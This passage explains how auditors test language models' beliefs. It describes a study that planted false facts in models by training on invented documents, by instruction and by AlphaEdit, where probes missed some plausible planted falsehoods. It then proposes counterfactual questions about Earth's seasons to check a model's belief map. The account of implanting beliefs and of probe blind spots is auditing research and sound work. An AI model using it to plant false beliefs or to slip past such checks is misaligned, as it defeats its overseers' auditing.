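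The instructed model shows why an auditor needs more than one test. It used the false claim in its work, and an ordinary probe classified the claim as true, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. AlphaEdit sometimes planted one consequence of a fact without the rest, which is more like memorising a sentence than understanding the fact.

Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to detect any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and truths. These probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones in the document-trained model. They missed all the events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces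 of that wording.

The main tests don't include asking any of these models for a map, but the models would be useful for testing maps. An auditor could ask all three altered models, and an untouched one, to map how to bake a cake. If (cakes, bake at, 450°F) appeared on the maps from all three altered models, the auditor couldn't tell from that link alone whether a model's belief was shallow or widely used. The auditor could then look for consequences that the documents never stated, such as a link from baking temperature to how quickly ovens wear out. If only the document-trained model drew such links, the map would contain information about the depth of the belief.

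The auditor would also need a comparison map on an unrelated topic. When training left out the ordinary web pages and the marker at the start of each invented document, the models mentioned the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions. A link could therefore appear on a map because training had made the model mention the planted fact too often. Slocum and colleagues also point out that they planted isolated facts, and a belief map usually covers a set of connected ones.

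### Testing the seasons map

The auditor can now test which links on the seasons map guide the model's answers. The question about whether both hemispheres have summer at the same time is a good start, but a model may have memorised the answer. Changing a premise makes this harder. Each question below should go in a new conversation, without the map, so that the model can't simply read the answer off it:

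| Change to Earth | Answer that follows the tilt links | Answer that follows the distance link |
|---|---|---|
| The axis stands upright | The seasons almost vanish | The seasons continue |
| The axis turns during the year so that the north always leans towards the Sun | The north has no winter | The seasons continue |
| Earth is nearest the Sun in July instead of January | Northern summers get slightly warmer | Summer and winter change places |

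If the answers always follow the tilt links, the distance link on the map probably plays little part in the model's reasoning. If a model leaves the distance link off its map but gives answers from the last column, it has drawn a correct map without the understanding that the map suggests. The question about a turning axis also tests whether the model knows that the axis keeps its direction during the orbit, which the original map left out. A model that answers it correctly probably knows this, even though the map earned no credit for it.

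Other questions can test whether a model uses both sunlight angle and day length to connect tilt to the seasons. One is whether the North Pole or the equator receives more sunlight over 24 hours at the June solstice, ignoring the atmosphere. The pole receives about a third more because the Sun never sets there, even though it is lower in the sky. A model that relies only on sunlight angle would choose the equator, while one that also uses day length should choose the pole.

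The auditor can then add pressure, such as messages from several speakers who say that summer comes when Earth is nearest the Sun.

The last question should be one that a model would get wrong if it had only memorised a correction. For example, the question could describe a planet whose axis isn't tilted and whose orbit takes it twice as far from its star at its farthest point as at its nearest. The planet would receive four times as much light at the nearest point, so the change in distance would bring summer to the whole planet at the same time. A model that has only learned to reject distance as an explanation would predict no seasons, while one that understands that distance matters little on Earth because the orbit is nearly circular should answer correctly.
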